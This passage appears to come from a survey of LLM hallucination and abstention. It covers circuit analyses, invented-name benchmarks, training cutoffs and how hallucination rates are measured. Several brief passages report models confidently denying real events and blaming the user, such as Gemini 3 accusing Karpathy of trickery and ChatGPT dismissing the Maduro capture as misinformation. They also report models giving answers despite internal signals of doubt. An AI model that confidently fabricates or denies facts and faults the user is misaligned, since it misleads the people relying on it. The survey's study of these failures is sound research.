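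Adding up the contributions layer by layer shows where in the network the preference forms. On unanswerable questions, the running total rose towards answering through the first 80% of the network, whatever the model eventually did. If the model went on to abstain, the total then dropped sharply below zero. If it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through and then fell, but too little to change the outcome. The sum counts only what each component adds directly, so it may understate the importance of early components that affect later ones.

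To find which components matter, the researchers attached a gate to each of the most promising ones, which could scale the component's output anywhere between zero and its normal size. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first with added pressure to open every gate and then with pressure to close every gate. They called a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite pressure to open. The two groups form the "commit-abstain circuit", which contains a median of 5.2% of a model's components. In all ten models, commitment-promoting components outnumbered abstention-promoting ones over the first 80% of the layers.

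These names can mislead because the gates respond to the difference between a component's contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions, not to whether it favours answering. For example, a component that adds 0 on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones helps the model abstain at the right time. Training therefore keeps its gate open, and the component counts as commitment-promoting.

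This may explain a result that Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. Removing the commitment-promoting components switched 31.7% of responses from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% the other way. It also lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when they removed the same number of random components. At least some of the commitment-promoting components apparently helped the models recognise unanswerable questions.

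Strengthening the components had effects closer to what their names suggest. When the researchers multiplied the output of the abstention-promoting components by up to three, the share of unanswerable questions in the test half that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable ones they declined rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the commitment-promoting components raised the first rate and lowered the second.

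Amplifying the commitment-promoting components to between 10 and 1,000 times their normal strength nearly eliminated wrongly declined questions, while amplifying the abstention-promoting ones still left many unanswerable questions answered. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the corrective components are too weak to guarantee abstention. But every token outside the 17 openings counts as answering, so a network too disturbed to produce sensible text would usually count as answering. The layer-by-layer totals are better evidence than this test for an early push to answer and a late correction.

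### The gap between internal signals and responses

If the components carry information that the final margin loses, a separate program might use it to make better decisions. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the circuit's contributions whether a question was answerable, and had it abstain when the predicted probability was too low. Decisions under this policy were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the margin. The table gives averages over the ten models and three benchmarks. The policy's rate of answering unanswerable questions was calculated from the other figures.

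| Decision made by | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's margin | 29.6% | 32.0% | 69.2% |
| The trained policy | about 25% | 12.7% | 81.4% |

Most of the gain comes from answering more of the answerable questions. The share of unanswerable questions that received an answer fell by only about 5 percentage points, so the policy does less to prevent unsupported answers than the overall figure suggests.

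The comparison also favours the policy, because it was trained on labelled questions from the same benchmarks, while the margin's threshold stayed at zero. On two benchmarks it wasn't trained on, the policy's average advantage over the margin was 6.9 points. HaMI, an existing method that trains a detector on the network's full internal activity, reached about 79% on the original three benchmarks. But a policy trained on random components outside the circuit did no better than the margin, so the circuit's components carry useful information.

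Ferrando and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, although its "unknown" feature separated them from known ones. Adding the "unknown" feature moved the answer towards "no", and adding the "known" feature moved it slightly towards "yes". In a related chat model, Gemma 2B, they also found a feature that was active on text about undisclosed or uncertain matters, such as a fire still under investigation. The feature's activation just before the model answered separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73.

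Models therefore give some answers that a classifier using their internal activity could have flagged as doubtful. But a classifier with an AUROC of 0.73 or 0.81 misclassifies many questions at any threshold, and even the trained policy made the wrong decision on 18.6% of questions. In some of these cases, the network may contain no usable sign that the question is unanswerable. Even when a classifier can detect such a sign, the model may have no mechanism that uses it.

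### Does abstaining or answering come first?

The findings on Haiku and the ten open models do not necessarily conflict, because they describe different things. The open models seem to build up a preference for answering and correct it late. Haiku seems to abstain by default, in the sense that its "can't answer" features are active unless other features suppress them. This does not mean that its early layers favour abstaining. In the Batkin prompt, features also pushed Haiku towards naming a sport, and a layer-by-layer total for that prompt might well rise towards answering before turning towards the apology.

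The questions also differ. The circuit that Lindsey and colleagues describe depends on names, and Batkin is an unfamiliar one. A question about an unsolved medical problem or a missing document may contain only familiar words, so "known entity" features could be active even though the question has no answer. The late correction in the open models may be a response to other clues, such as a passage that doesn't mention the subject of the question.

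The models may also really differ. Haiku is a commercial product whose developer trained it against guessing, while Gemma 2 2B, without steering, placed an unfamiliar player in Berlin. Abstention by default could be a result of Anthropic's training rather than a general property of chat models. The two methods can't settle this because one traces features through a few chosen prompts and the other averages the contributions of whole components over thousands of questions. Anthropic could calculate the margin layer by layer in Haiku, and outside researchers could trace features in the open models on questions about invented people.

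### Features for harmful requests

Safety refusals in Haiku often begin with the same apology but come from different features. Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular kinds of harm that are active mostly on ordinary text like that used in pretraining. These feed into general "harmful request" features, which are typically active when a user asks the assistant for something harmful and lead it to refuse. Feature sets trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. The researchers therefore suggest that Haiku learned about separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning connected them to form these general features.

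That resembles the explanation for abstention, in which pretraining provides a way to recognise names and fine-tuning connects it to a response. But recognising a name suppresses abstention, while recognising harm triggers refusal. A model that fails to recognise a name will therefore tend to decline a question it could perhaps have answered, and one that fails to recognise harm will tend to comply with a harmful request.

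The evidence that fine-tuning formed the "harmful request" features is indirect. Pretraining text contains few refusals by an assistant, so features trained on that text might not capture a refusal mechanism that existed before fine-tuning. The base models that Kissane and colleagues tested refused about half of the harmful requests, which suggests that part of the mechanism did exist by then. Refusal in Haiku involves several dozen features in loosely separate groups, so it is unlikely to work as a single switch. Part of the refusal mechanism may also serve abstention, since Son and colleagues found overlap between the two.

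## Tests on things absent from the training data

Researchers rarely have a released model's training data, so they can't easily tell whether it has learned a particular fact. They can avoid this problem by asking about an invented name. If a battle never happened, any date a model gives for it is made up. Events after the knowledge cutoff are also absent from the training data, as is most information about the model itself. But these things are real, so a model can be wrong about them by inventing details or by denying them.

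### How an invented battle gets a date and a place

For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated more than 60,000 names of things that don't appear to exist, including "Battle for Wagner". Suppose a user asks a model where the Battle for Wagner took place. The steps below are hypothetical.

1. The parts of the name suggest a category. "Battle for" usually introduces a military event. "Wagner" is a composer, a Russian mercenary company and a fort in South Carolina that Union troops attacked in 1863.
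2. The question presupposes that the battle happened. People seldom ask where an event took place unless it did, so in ordinary text a place is a likely continuation.
3. The category supplies typical details. Accounts of battles give a date, two sides, an outcome and casualties, so a plausible account of an unfamiliar battle contains them too.
4. Each detail becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one.

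In an example with invented numbers, the model gives 1863 a probability of only 0.2 as the year. Once "1863" is in the response, "Union forces" has a probability of 0.95 and "South Carolina" 0.9. All three together have a probability of 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.17. A program that checked the probability of each detail separately would flag the year and pass the other two, although they depend entirely on the year.

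*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes the effect of false premises to associations between sequences of words. A false premise in the prompt strengthens the association with a wrong output, just as mentioning "Lion King" strengthens the association with "Elton John". Some models have internal signals for unfamiliar names that could interrupt this process, though perhaps less reliably when a name is made of familiar words, like "Battle for Wagner".

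### Errors that lead to more errors

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named the fourth step snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, which tested it on ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions, asking whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities.

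GPT-4 and ChatGPT began their answers with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. Some of the questions need several steps of reasoning, which the network can't complete while producing one token, so the first word was often wrong. GPT-4 got 16.6% of the questions right and ChatGPT 39.9%. The models then gave false reasons for their wrong answers. For example, GPT-4 answered that a senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, and named John P. Hale. In a separate conversation, it said that Hale had gone to Bowdoin.

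GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. A general habit of replying "no" could explain this for the prime numbers, where "no" was the wrong answer to the original question and the right answer to the check. It can't explain the results for senators and flights, where the wrong answer to the original question was "yes". The first word of a response can evidently lead a model to state claims that it would otherwise reject.

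Telling the models to reason before answering eliminated the errors about senators and greatly reduced the others. Reasoning is less likely to help with "Battle for Wagner", because there is no stored fact to retrieve. At most, it could reveal that the model has no information about the battle.

Snowballing may also affect longer responses. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compared how often Qwen3 models made an unsupported claim right after another unsupported claim and right after a supported one. The first rate was 1.28 times the second in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 2.85 times in the largest (8 billion). Some of this difference reflects the topic, since a model that has learned little about a subject will make many unsupported claims in a row. Among responses that contained both kinds of claim, the ratios were lower, at 1.08 and 1.71.

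That restriction doesn't completely remove the problem. A model may have learned about a person's career but not their childhood, and its unsupported claims would then cluster even if none of them caused another. The rising ratio also doesn't mean that larger models make more errors overall.

### More than 60,000 invented names

Jung and Gonen invented names by combining a common pattern from a category of real names with a rarer word from the same category. They made "Battle for Wagner" this way from the names of historical events. For technical terms, they replaced half of the words in a real term, sometimes with a blend of two words. For example, they blended "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule" and turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry".

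They then searched Dolma, a public collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text, and discarded every name that appeared there in any of four capitalisation styles. This left 62,411 names, of which 36,901 were technical terms.

An exact search can't prove that something doesn't exist, because Dolma's text ends in 2023 and a real event may appear in it under a different name. "Battle for Wagner", for example, could be a clumsy reference to the attack on Fort Wagner. Two people who rated a sample found the invented names of events, works and places about as plausible as rare real ones, but rated them lower for specificity, at 2.64 on a five-point scale compared with 3.62 for the real names.

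The researchers asked six open 7-to-12-billion-parameter models four kinds of question about each name. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the responses, and any it didn't label an abstention counted as a hallucination. The table gives average hallucination rates for the six models. Most of the figures are calculated from the published results.

| Question | All names | Historical events |
|---|---|---|
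| Does it exist? | 16.2% | 16.8% |
| When did it happen or begin? | 22.0% | 28.0% |
| Where did it happen or begin? | 28.7% | 34.3% |
| What does it mean, or what was it? | 33.4% | 33.1% |

The models therefore described many things whose existence they would have denied if asked directly. This fits the second step above, in which a question that presupposes a battle makes an answer more likely. But a model that replied "no" to every question about existence would get a perfect score on the first row without recognising anything. The questions about dates also presuppose that the thing exists, yet the models invented fewer answers to them than to the questions about meaning. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning allows a wider range of plausible answers.

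Hallucination rates varied far more between models than between questions. Across all four questions, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated 7.3% of the time, Mistral 7B 33.9% and Gemma 3 12B 73.3%. Gemma 3 accepted 51% of the invented historical events as real and, when asked what the events were, described 90% of them. It placed a nonexistent "Delta Air train crash" in North Tarrytown, New York. Without Gemma 3, the average falls to 10.2% for the question about existence and 22.8% for the question about meaning, so the gap between the two doesn't depend on that model. Gemma 2 9B, an earlier model from the same developer, averaged 16.5%.

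Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 still included false claims about related things.

### Larger, reasoning and commercial models

They also tested other models on smaller sets of 1,060 terms and 1,200 other names. The averages below, calculated from their results, give the two sets equal weight. The last column combines the questions about meaning, date and place.

| Model | Accepts that it exists | Invents details |
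|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15.2% | 23.5% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5.9% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.4% | 25.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.4% | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 12.3% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.0% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.1% | 25.2% |

Larger models aren't consistently more reliable on these tests. In the Qwen 3 family, models invented details less often as size increased to 14 billion parameters, then much more often at 32 billion. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model invented details more than three times as often as the 8-billion one. A larger model has more material for building a plausible account, but its developer may also have trained it differently after pretraining, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of size.

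The two reasoning models show the largest gap between the columns. GPT-OSS 20B accepted fewer than 5% of the names as real when asked, yet it invented details in most of its other responses. This is weak evidence that reasoning itself causes the gap, because the test didn't include versions of these models without reasoning training. DeepSeek made the other reasoning model by fine-tuning a Qwen model on a larger model's responses, so it may have learned to invent details from those responses.

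More reasoning appeared to help GPT-OSS, which hallucinated less at its medium setting than at its low one. But at the medium setting, many responses reached the length limit before giving an answer, and the researchers left them out. For questions about where a term came from, only a quarter of the responses were complete.

Specialist training also had mixed results. MedGemma, a medical model, hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model of the same size. SaulLM, a legal model, hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model it was based on.

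The Gemini models date from 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged its own responses. Jung and Gonen note that chatbots with web search often abstain correctly because the search finds nothing.

### Abstaining on real names

To check whether low hallucination rates came from abstaining on everything, Jung and Gonen also asked about real names that appear at least 500 times in Dolma. Many models abstained much more often on the invented names than on the real ones. But the three with the lowest hallucination rates, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on the real names, so their low rates seem to come partly from a general tendency to decline.

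A tendency to abstain can still be useful. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which asks about real entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a description that matched the entity 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, which leaves abstention rates of about 31% and 3%. Llama thus gave fewer wrong answers than Gemma by abstaining more often, and it still got as many right.

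GPT-OSS 20B declined to answer 56% of the questions in *KGHaluBench* but invented details for most of the names in the other test. The two tests use different questions and prompts, so neither rate describes how the model behaves in general.

The results for invented names may carry over to obscure real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and set of names, abstention rates on invented names correlated at 0.755 with those on real names that appear at most 15 times in Dolma, but at only 0.322 with those on common names. Rare names resemble facts that appear once in the training text, for which theory also predicts frequent errors. However, abstaining is not always right for a rare name, as it is for an invented one, because the model may have learned something about it.

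### Why models can't read off their own cutoff

With a real event, the model would also need to work out whether it happened too late to be in the training data. Pretraining text isn't labeled with the date when collection stopped. A model could try to infer that date from the latest events it has learned about, but coverage of the last few months is thin because people go on writing about an event for years, and the training data contain only the first few weeks of text about an event just before the cutoff.

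Training data can also end at different times for different sources. *Dated Data* defines a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that the model predicts best. The study collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well open models predicted each version.

The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model was best at predicting versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its data were from before 2023, many of them old copies in collections of web pages. Models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, were best at predicting versions from March 2020, and the Pile's developers had included a copy from that month three times. A developer can therefore truthfully say that the data run to 2023 even though much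 of what the model reproduces is several years older.

A model's statement about its cutoff may come from text about other models. In *LLMLagBench*, GPT-OSS 120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, while OpenAI stated July 2024 and the tests found a drop in knowledge at September 2023. OpenChat 3.5 also gave September 2021, and Amazon's Nova Lite gave October 2021. GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, had a September 2021 cutoff, so these models may have learned the date from ChatGPT's responses or from articles about it.

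Results from tests of knowledge can also be hard to interpret. For Claude Sonnet 4, *LLMLagBench* found an average score of 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The study suggests the first drop may mark the end of one phase of training. But at least a dozen models from nine developers had a drop in the same month, so it seems more likely that the questions became harder at that point, or that less text about later events was available to all developers.

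### Questions about later events

*LLMLagBench* contains 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, such as on what date the actor Adan Canto died. The prompt tells the model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. The rates below are for events after the last drop in each model's accuracy.

| Model | Declined to answer |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 99% |
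| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% |
| Grok 4 | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13% |

Some models decline nearly every question about events they haven't learned about, while others answer most of them. A few of those answers may be right, since a model has an even chance of guessing who won a tennis match. Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS also invented details for many of the nonexistent names, which suggests that their tendency to answer isn't limited to one type of question.

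Some questions depend on a recent event without mentioning it. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in workers' blood required action. The level matched an EU limit set in February 2024, but the model relied on older US standards and gave no sign that its information might be out of date.

Developers can put today's date in the system prompt. A model can then infer that time has passed since its training and reply that an event may be too recent for it to have learned about. But the date adds no information about recent events, and the model needs a good estimate of its own training cutoff to use the date well. A model with data up to 2023 that gives its cutoff as September 2021 might decline questions it could answer. Published measurements of how much the date helps are hard to find.

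*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) describes a test of a related ability, in which a model must act as if its knowledge ended in a certain year and say whether a later historical event has ever occurred. The test uses 900 events that the model can date correctly, and the expected answer is "no". That makes sense for simulating the past, but outside a simulation, "no" is the wrong answer about a real event after the cutoff.

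### Denying real events

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy had access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model was pretrained on data only through 2024 and at first had no internet connection. When Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025, it rejected the claim and accused him of trickery. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that once the model confirmed the year, it described its state as "temporal shock".

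The press reports all rely on Karpathy's account of one conversation, but a newsletter writer described something similar in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong. While editing a nonfiction text about recent events in AI, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it "must treat this as a purely fictional scenario", possibly because the text mentioning 2025 in its training data was mostly forecasts and fiction, as nobody had yet written news from that year.

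On 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, WIRED asked several chatbots why the US had invaded and captured him. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, which quotes WIRED's report, the magazine used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and also tried Perplexity, a search service. ChatGPT replied that the invasion hadn't happened. The critic Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, quotes its explanations for the user's "confusion", which included sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity also got the event wrong, but Claude and Gemini didn't.

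WIRED called the error expected behaviour because this version of ChatGPT had a cutoff of September 2024. An article in Columbia Journalism Review disputes that explanation, arguing that if the cutoff were the real limit, every response would have been out of date. Researchers at the Tow Center put the question to ChatGPT again and found that this wasn't the case. The cutoff explains why the model had no stored information about the capture, but not why the chatbot didn't look for any or why it denied the event instead of admitting that it might be too recent.

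ChatGPT's response would have been correct if the invasion had been made up. The table compares three ways to respond to a question about an event that isn't in the training data.

| Response | Invented event | Real event after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Gives specific details | False | Usually false |
| Replies that it never happened | True | False |
| Replies that it has no record and that the event may be too recent | True | True |

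Only the third response is safe in both cases. A false denial is also a hallucination, but PhantomBench penalises only responses that treat the name as real, so a model could score well by denying everything it doesn't recognise. Training could therefore encourage false denials unless developers include real events from after the cutoff as well as invented names.

Graders can miss these errors too. In an example from *LLMLagBench*, a model is asked when the boxer George Foreman died and replies that he is still alive as of 2025. Foreman died in March 2025, but the grading model might give this answer a high score because it sounds reasonable.

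### Questions about newer models and the model itself

A user might ask a model with a 2023 cutoff what is new in GPT-5. The name fits a familiar series, and announcements of earlier versions suggest that the new one is faster and more accurate, so the model can write a plausible answer without any information about GPT-5. Tests of this kind of question are hard to find, but the invented names in PhantomBench are similar because they follow a familiar pattern in an unfamiliar combination.

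Questions about the model itself raise a similar problem. Developers collect most of the pretraining text before they release a model, so the text contains little about that model but a lot about older systems such as ChatGPT. The model can learn its name from post-training examples or get it from a system prompt. Without either, the most likely continuation of "I am" may be another system's name.

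Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found such confusion about identity in 7 of 27 models. They also collected earlier reports, in which GPT-4 had called itself GPT-3 and Google's Gemini-Pro had claimed, in Chinese, to be Baidu's Wenxin. They compared the models' outputs to test whether developers had copied each other's models, and found that the confused models produced distinct text. They concluded that hallucination caused the confusion. The distinct outputs are good evidence against simple rebranding, but they don't rule out that a model learned another's name from text the other model had written.

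Reasoning models released in 2025 did better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 outside their usual chat products. The models named the right family in 314 of 320 trials but never gave their exact model name. A developer can teach a family name once and reuse it, but the version name changes with each release.

In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) used indirect prompts, such as puzzles and stories, to try to get 16 models to misidentify themselves. The models directly claimed a wrong identity in 0% to 82% of conversations. The researchers designed the prompts to cause confusion and followed up when a model avoided the question, so these aren't error rates for ordinary questions. The differences between versions are more informative, with the rate falling from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6, and from 74% for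 Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers strengthened the newer models' training on their own identity, but they couldn't confirm this without access to that training.

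## How often released models guess

Most people ask chatbots about things that exist, so results on invented names are a poor guide to how often a model guesses in ordinary use. Tests with real questions are a better guide, but they divide the number of wrong answers by different totals, and the choice of total can change which model looks better.

### One set of results, five measures

The table gives five measures of the SimpleQA responses that Kalai and colleagues use as their example. gpt-5-thinking-mini left about half of the questions unanswered, and o4-mini almost none. The last three rows are calculated from OpenAI's figures.

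| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right, out of all questions | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, out of questions answered | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |
| Right minus wrong, in percentage points | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini is ahead only on accuracy. The third row gives the risk, which matters most to someone deciding whether to trust an answer. The fourth row leaves out the questions each model got right, to show what the model does when it can't answer correctly. On the remaining questions, o4-mini almost always gave a wrong answer, while gpt-5-thinking-mini did so a third of the time.

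In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported hallucination rates on PersonQA, its set of questions about public figures. The rate was 16% for the older o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. o3 also got more questions right than o1 (59% compared with 47%), so part of the rise came from answering more often. That doesn't explain o4-mini's higher rate, since it got only 36% right. The rise didn't continue in every later model. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini.

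### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

The most widely reported comparison of current models comes from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. Its test, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, according to the results page for the first version (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*). The models under test cannot search the web.

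The test defines its hallucination rate as

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

This measure is the same as the fourth one in the SimpleQA table, except that partly right answers have their own category. The test also has a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the test launched, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 44 on the same version of the test.

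The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all its responses. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more* reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in April 2026, at 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The model failed to answer 43% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 86% of those, or about 37% of all questions. Only about 6% of its responses were abstentions or partly right answers.

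OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors, according to bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news report. GPT-5.5's individual claims were correct 23% more often, but the number of factual errors fell by only 3%, which could happen if it made more claims per response. OpenAI cautions that these conversations don't represent ordinary use.

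A low hallucination rate doesn't always mean a model is good, since a model that never answered would have a rate of 0%. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the test, at 1%. Kalai and colleagues explain why a small model can recognise its limits more easily. If it has learned no Māori, it can decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to judge whether its answer is likely to be right. But a small model could also get a rate of 1% by declining nearly every question.

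The rate can also rise without any new errors. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 20/60, or 33%. If further training leads it to answer 20 of the abstained questions correctly, the rate rises to 20/40, or 50%, with the same 20 errors. The formula also doesn't separate abstentions from safety refusals, so refusing a medical question as too dangerous counts the same as abstaining for lack of knowledge.

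### The latest results

Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026. The table combines figures from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the published ones, so rows may not add up exactly.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
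| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5%* | 37%* | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65%* | 17%* | 17%* | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2%* | 50%* | 4% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22%* | 10%* | about 69%* | 46 |

GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was also 50%. Google had released both Gemini 4 models only to selected users at that point, so most people were still using models that guess more.

Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, but Fable 5.1 gave about 20 more right answers and about 20 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Argon. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

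The formula for the hallucination rate is the same in both versions of the test, but the questions differ. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for the new version, half the original number. Removing easy questions should have little direct effect on the hallucination rate, because the formula ignores questions that a model answers correctly. Astra's rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%, but Argon's fell from 15% to 4%. Many of Argon's errors may have been on the removed questions, or its settings may have changed between the tests. Either way, rates from the two versions can't be safely compared.

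### Accuracy and abstention can move separately

Models can abstain more without having learned much less, as Google's did in early 2026. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 56% to 55%, according to Artificial Analysis. Since 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 50%, its predecessor's must have been about 88%. Wrong answers therefore fell by about 16 per 100 questions, while right answers fell by one.

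This improvement didn't extend to every task. In initial trials of The Decoder's own fact-checking test, Gemini 3.1 Pro verified only about a quarter of the statements, even fewer than Gemini 3 Pro.

By contrast, the hallucination rate of Anthropic's Opus models rose in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%. The Decoder attributes the increase to Opus 5 answering more often when it is uncertain. Some of the increase could also come from Opus 5 having learned more, as in the example with 100 questions.

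Argon's results on the first version of the test show that a more cautious model can give fewer right answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports 50% accuracy and a 15% hallucination rate for Argon, compared with 63% and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Argon therefore got about 7.5% of all questions wrong and Astra about 19%. Each wrong answer cancels one right answer, so their net scores were 42 and 43. Astra would lead by 13 points if errors carried no penalty, but at 3 points per error, Argon would score about 28 and Astra about 6. They would tie at about 1.1 points per error.

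Artificial Analysis includes the test in its Intelligence Index, a well-known ranking of models, so developers have a reason to care about these rates. Version 5 gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and 100 wrong, and leaves 400 unanswered. One more guess raises its expected score only if it has more than a 56% chance of being right. For a model with Claude Opus 5.5's results, the threshold is about 84%. Kalai and colleagues want established leaderboards to stop rewarding guesses. This one already discourages low-confidence guesses, although the confidence needed to justify an answer depends on how the model does on the other questions.

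### Questions that should not get a direct answer

Every question in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience has a right answer, so abstaining is never the best possible response. *AbstentionBench* tests 20 leading models of 2025 on questions they should decline, drawn from 20 datasets. The main kinds of question are below, with invented examples.

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| The answer is unknown | How many people will live in Lagos in 2090? |
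| Necessary information is missing | How long does the drive to Lyon take? |
| The question assumes something false | Why did Einstein turn down the Nobel Prize? |
| The answer depends on opinion | Which Beatles album is the best? |
| The model's information may be out of date | Who is the prime minister of Japan? |

Most of these questions are recognizably unanswerable from their wording, unlike a question about a birthday the model never learned, so a model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

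Larger models did little better than smaller ones on *AbstentionBench*. Fine-tuning models to reason reduced their ability to abstain by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where developers train reasoning most directly. Right-or-wrong rewards may explain this, since they reduced abstention in several open models in the training experiments.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable, but often fail to use it to abstain explicitly. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap between internal signals and responses in ten open models. If reasoning models already have the information, they may not need longer reasoning to abstain.

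The effect of reasoning varies, though. Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier OpenAI models, especially when it reasons. Reasoning may help a model check its answer to an ordinary question but also help it fill a gap in a defective one, for example by assuming that the drive to Lyon starts in Paris. Gemini 4 Argon got its low hallucination rate at its highest reasoning setting, so reasoning training doesn't have to produce a model that always answers. But more reasoning doesn't necessarily help. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, Astra scored 44 at the "high" setting and 43 at each of the two higher settings.

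### Longer conversations and web search

*HalluHard* (2026) tests models in conditions closer to real use, with web search and conversations of several turns. Each of its 950 opening questions begins a conversation about law, research, medicine or programming, and an early error can lead to more errors in later turns.

The test counts a claim as a hallucination if either its reference or its content fails the check. This definition is broader than "a plausible false statement", since a true statement about a court case could count as a hallucination if the model cited a case that doesn't exist.

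In *HalluHard*, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. The same model took both versions of the test, so this is good evidence that search helps. But search doesn't eliminate hallucination, at least for a model released in 2025 on questions chosen to be hard. These rates aren't comparable with those from AA-Omniscience, which count different things. *HalluHard* also found that model size, reasoning effort, the turn in the conversation and the kind of question all affected the rate.

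Search works better on short factual questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a study by the start-up Oumi for the New York Times. Oumi entered 4,326 SimpleQA questions into Google and checked the AI summaries above the search results. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% of the time by February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

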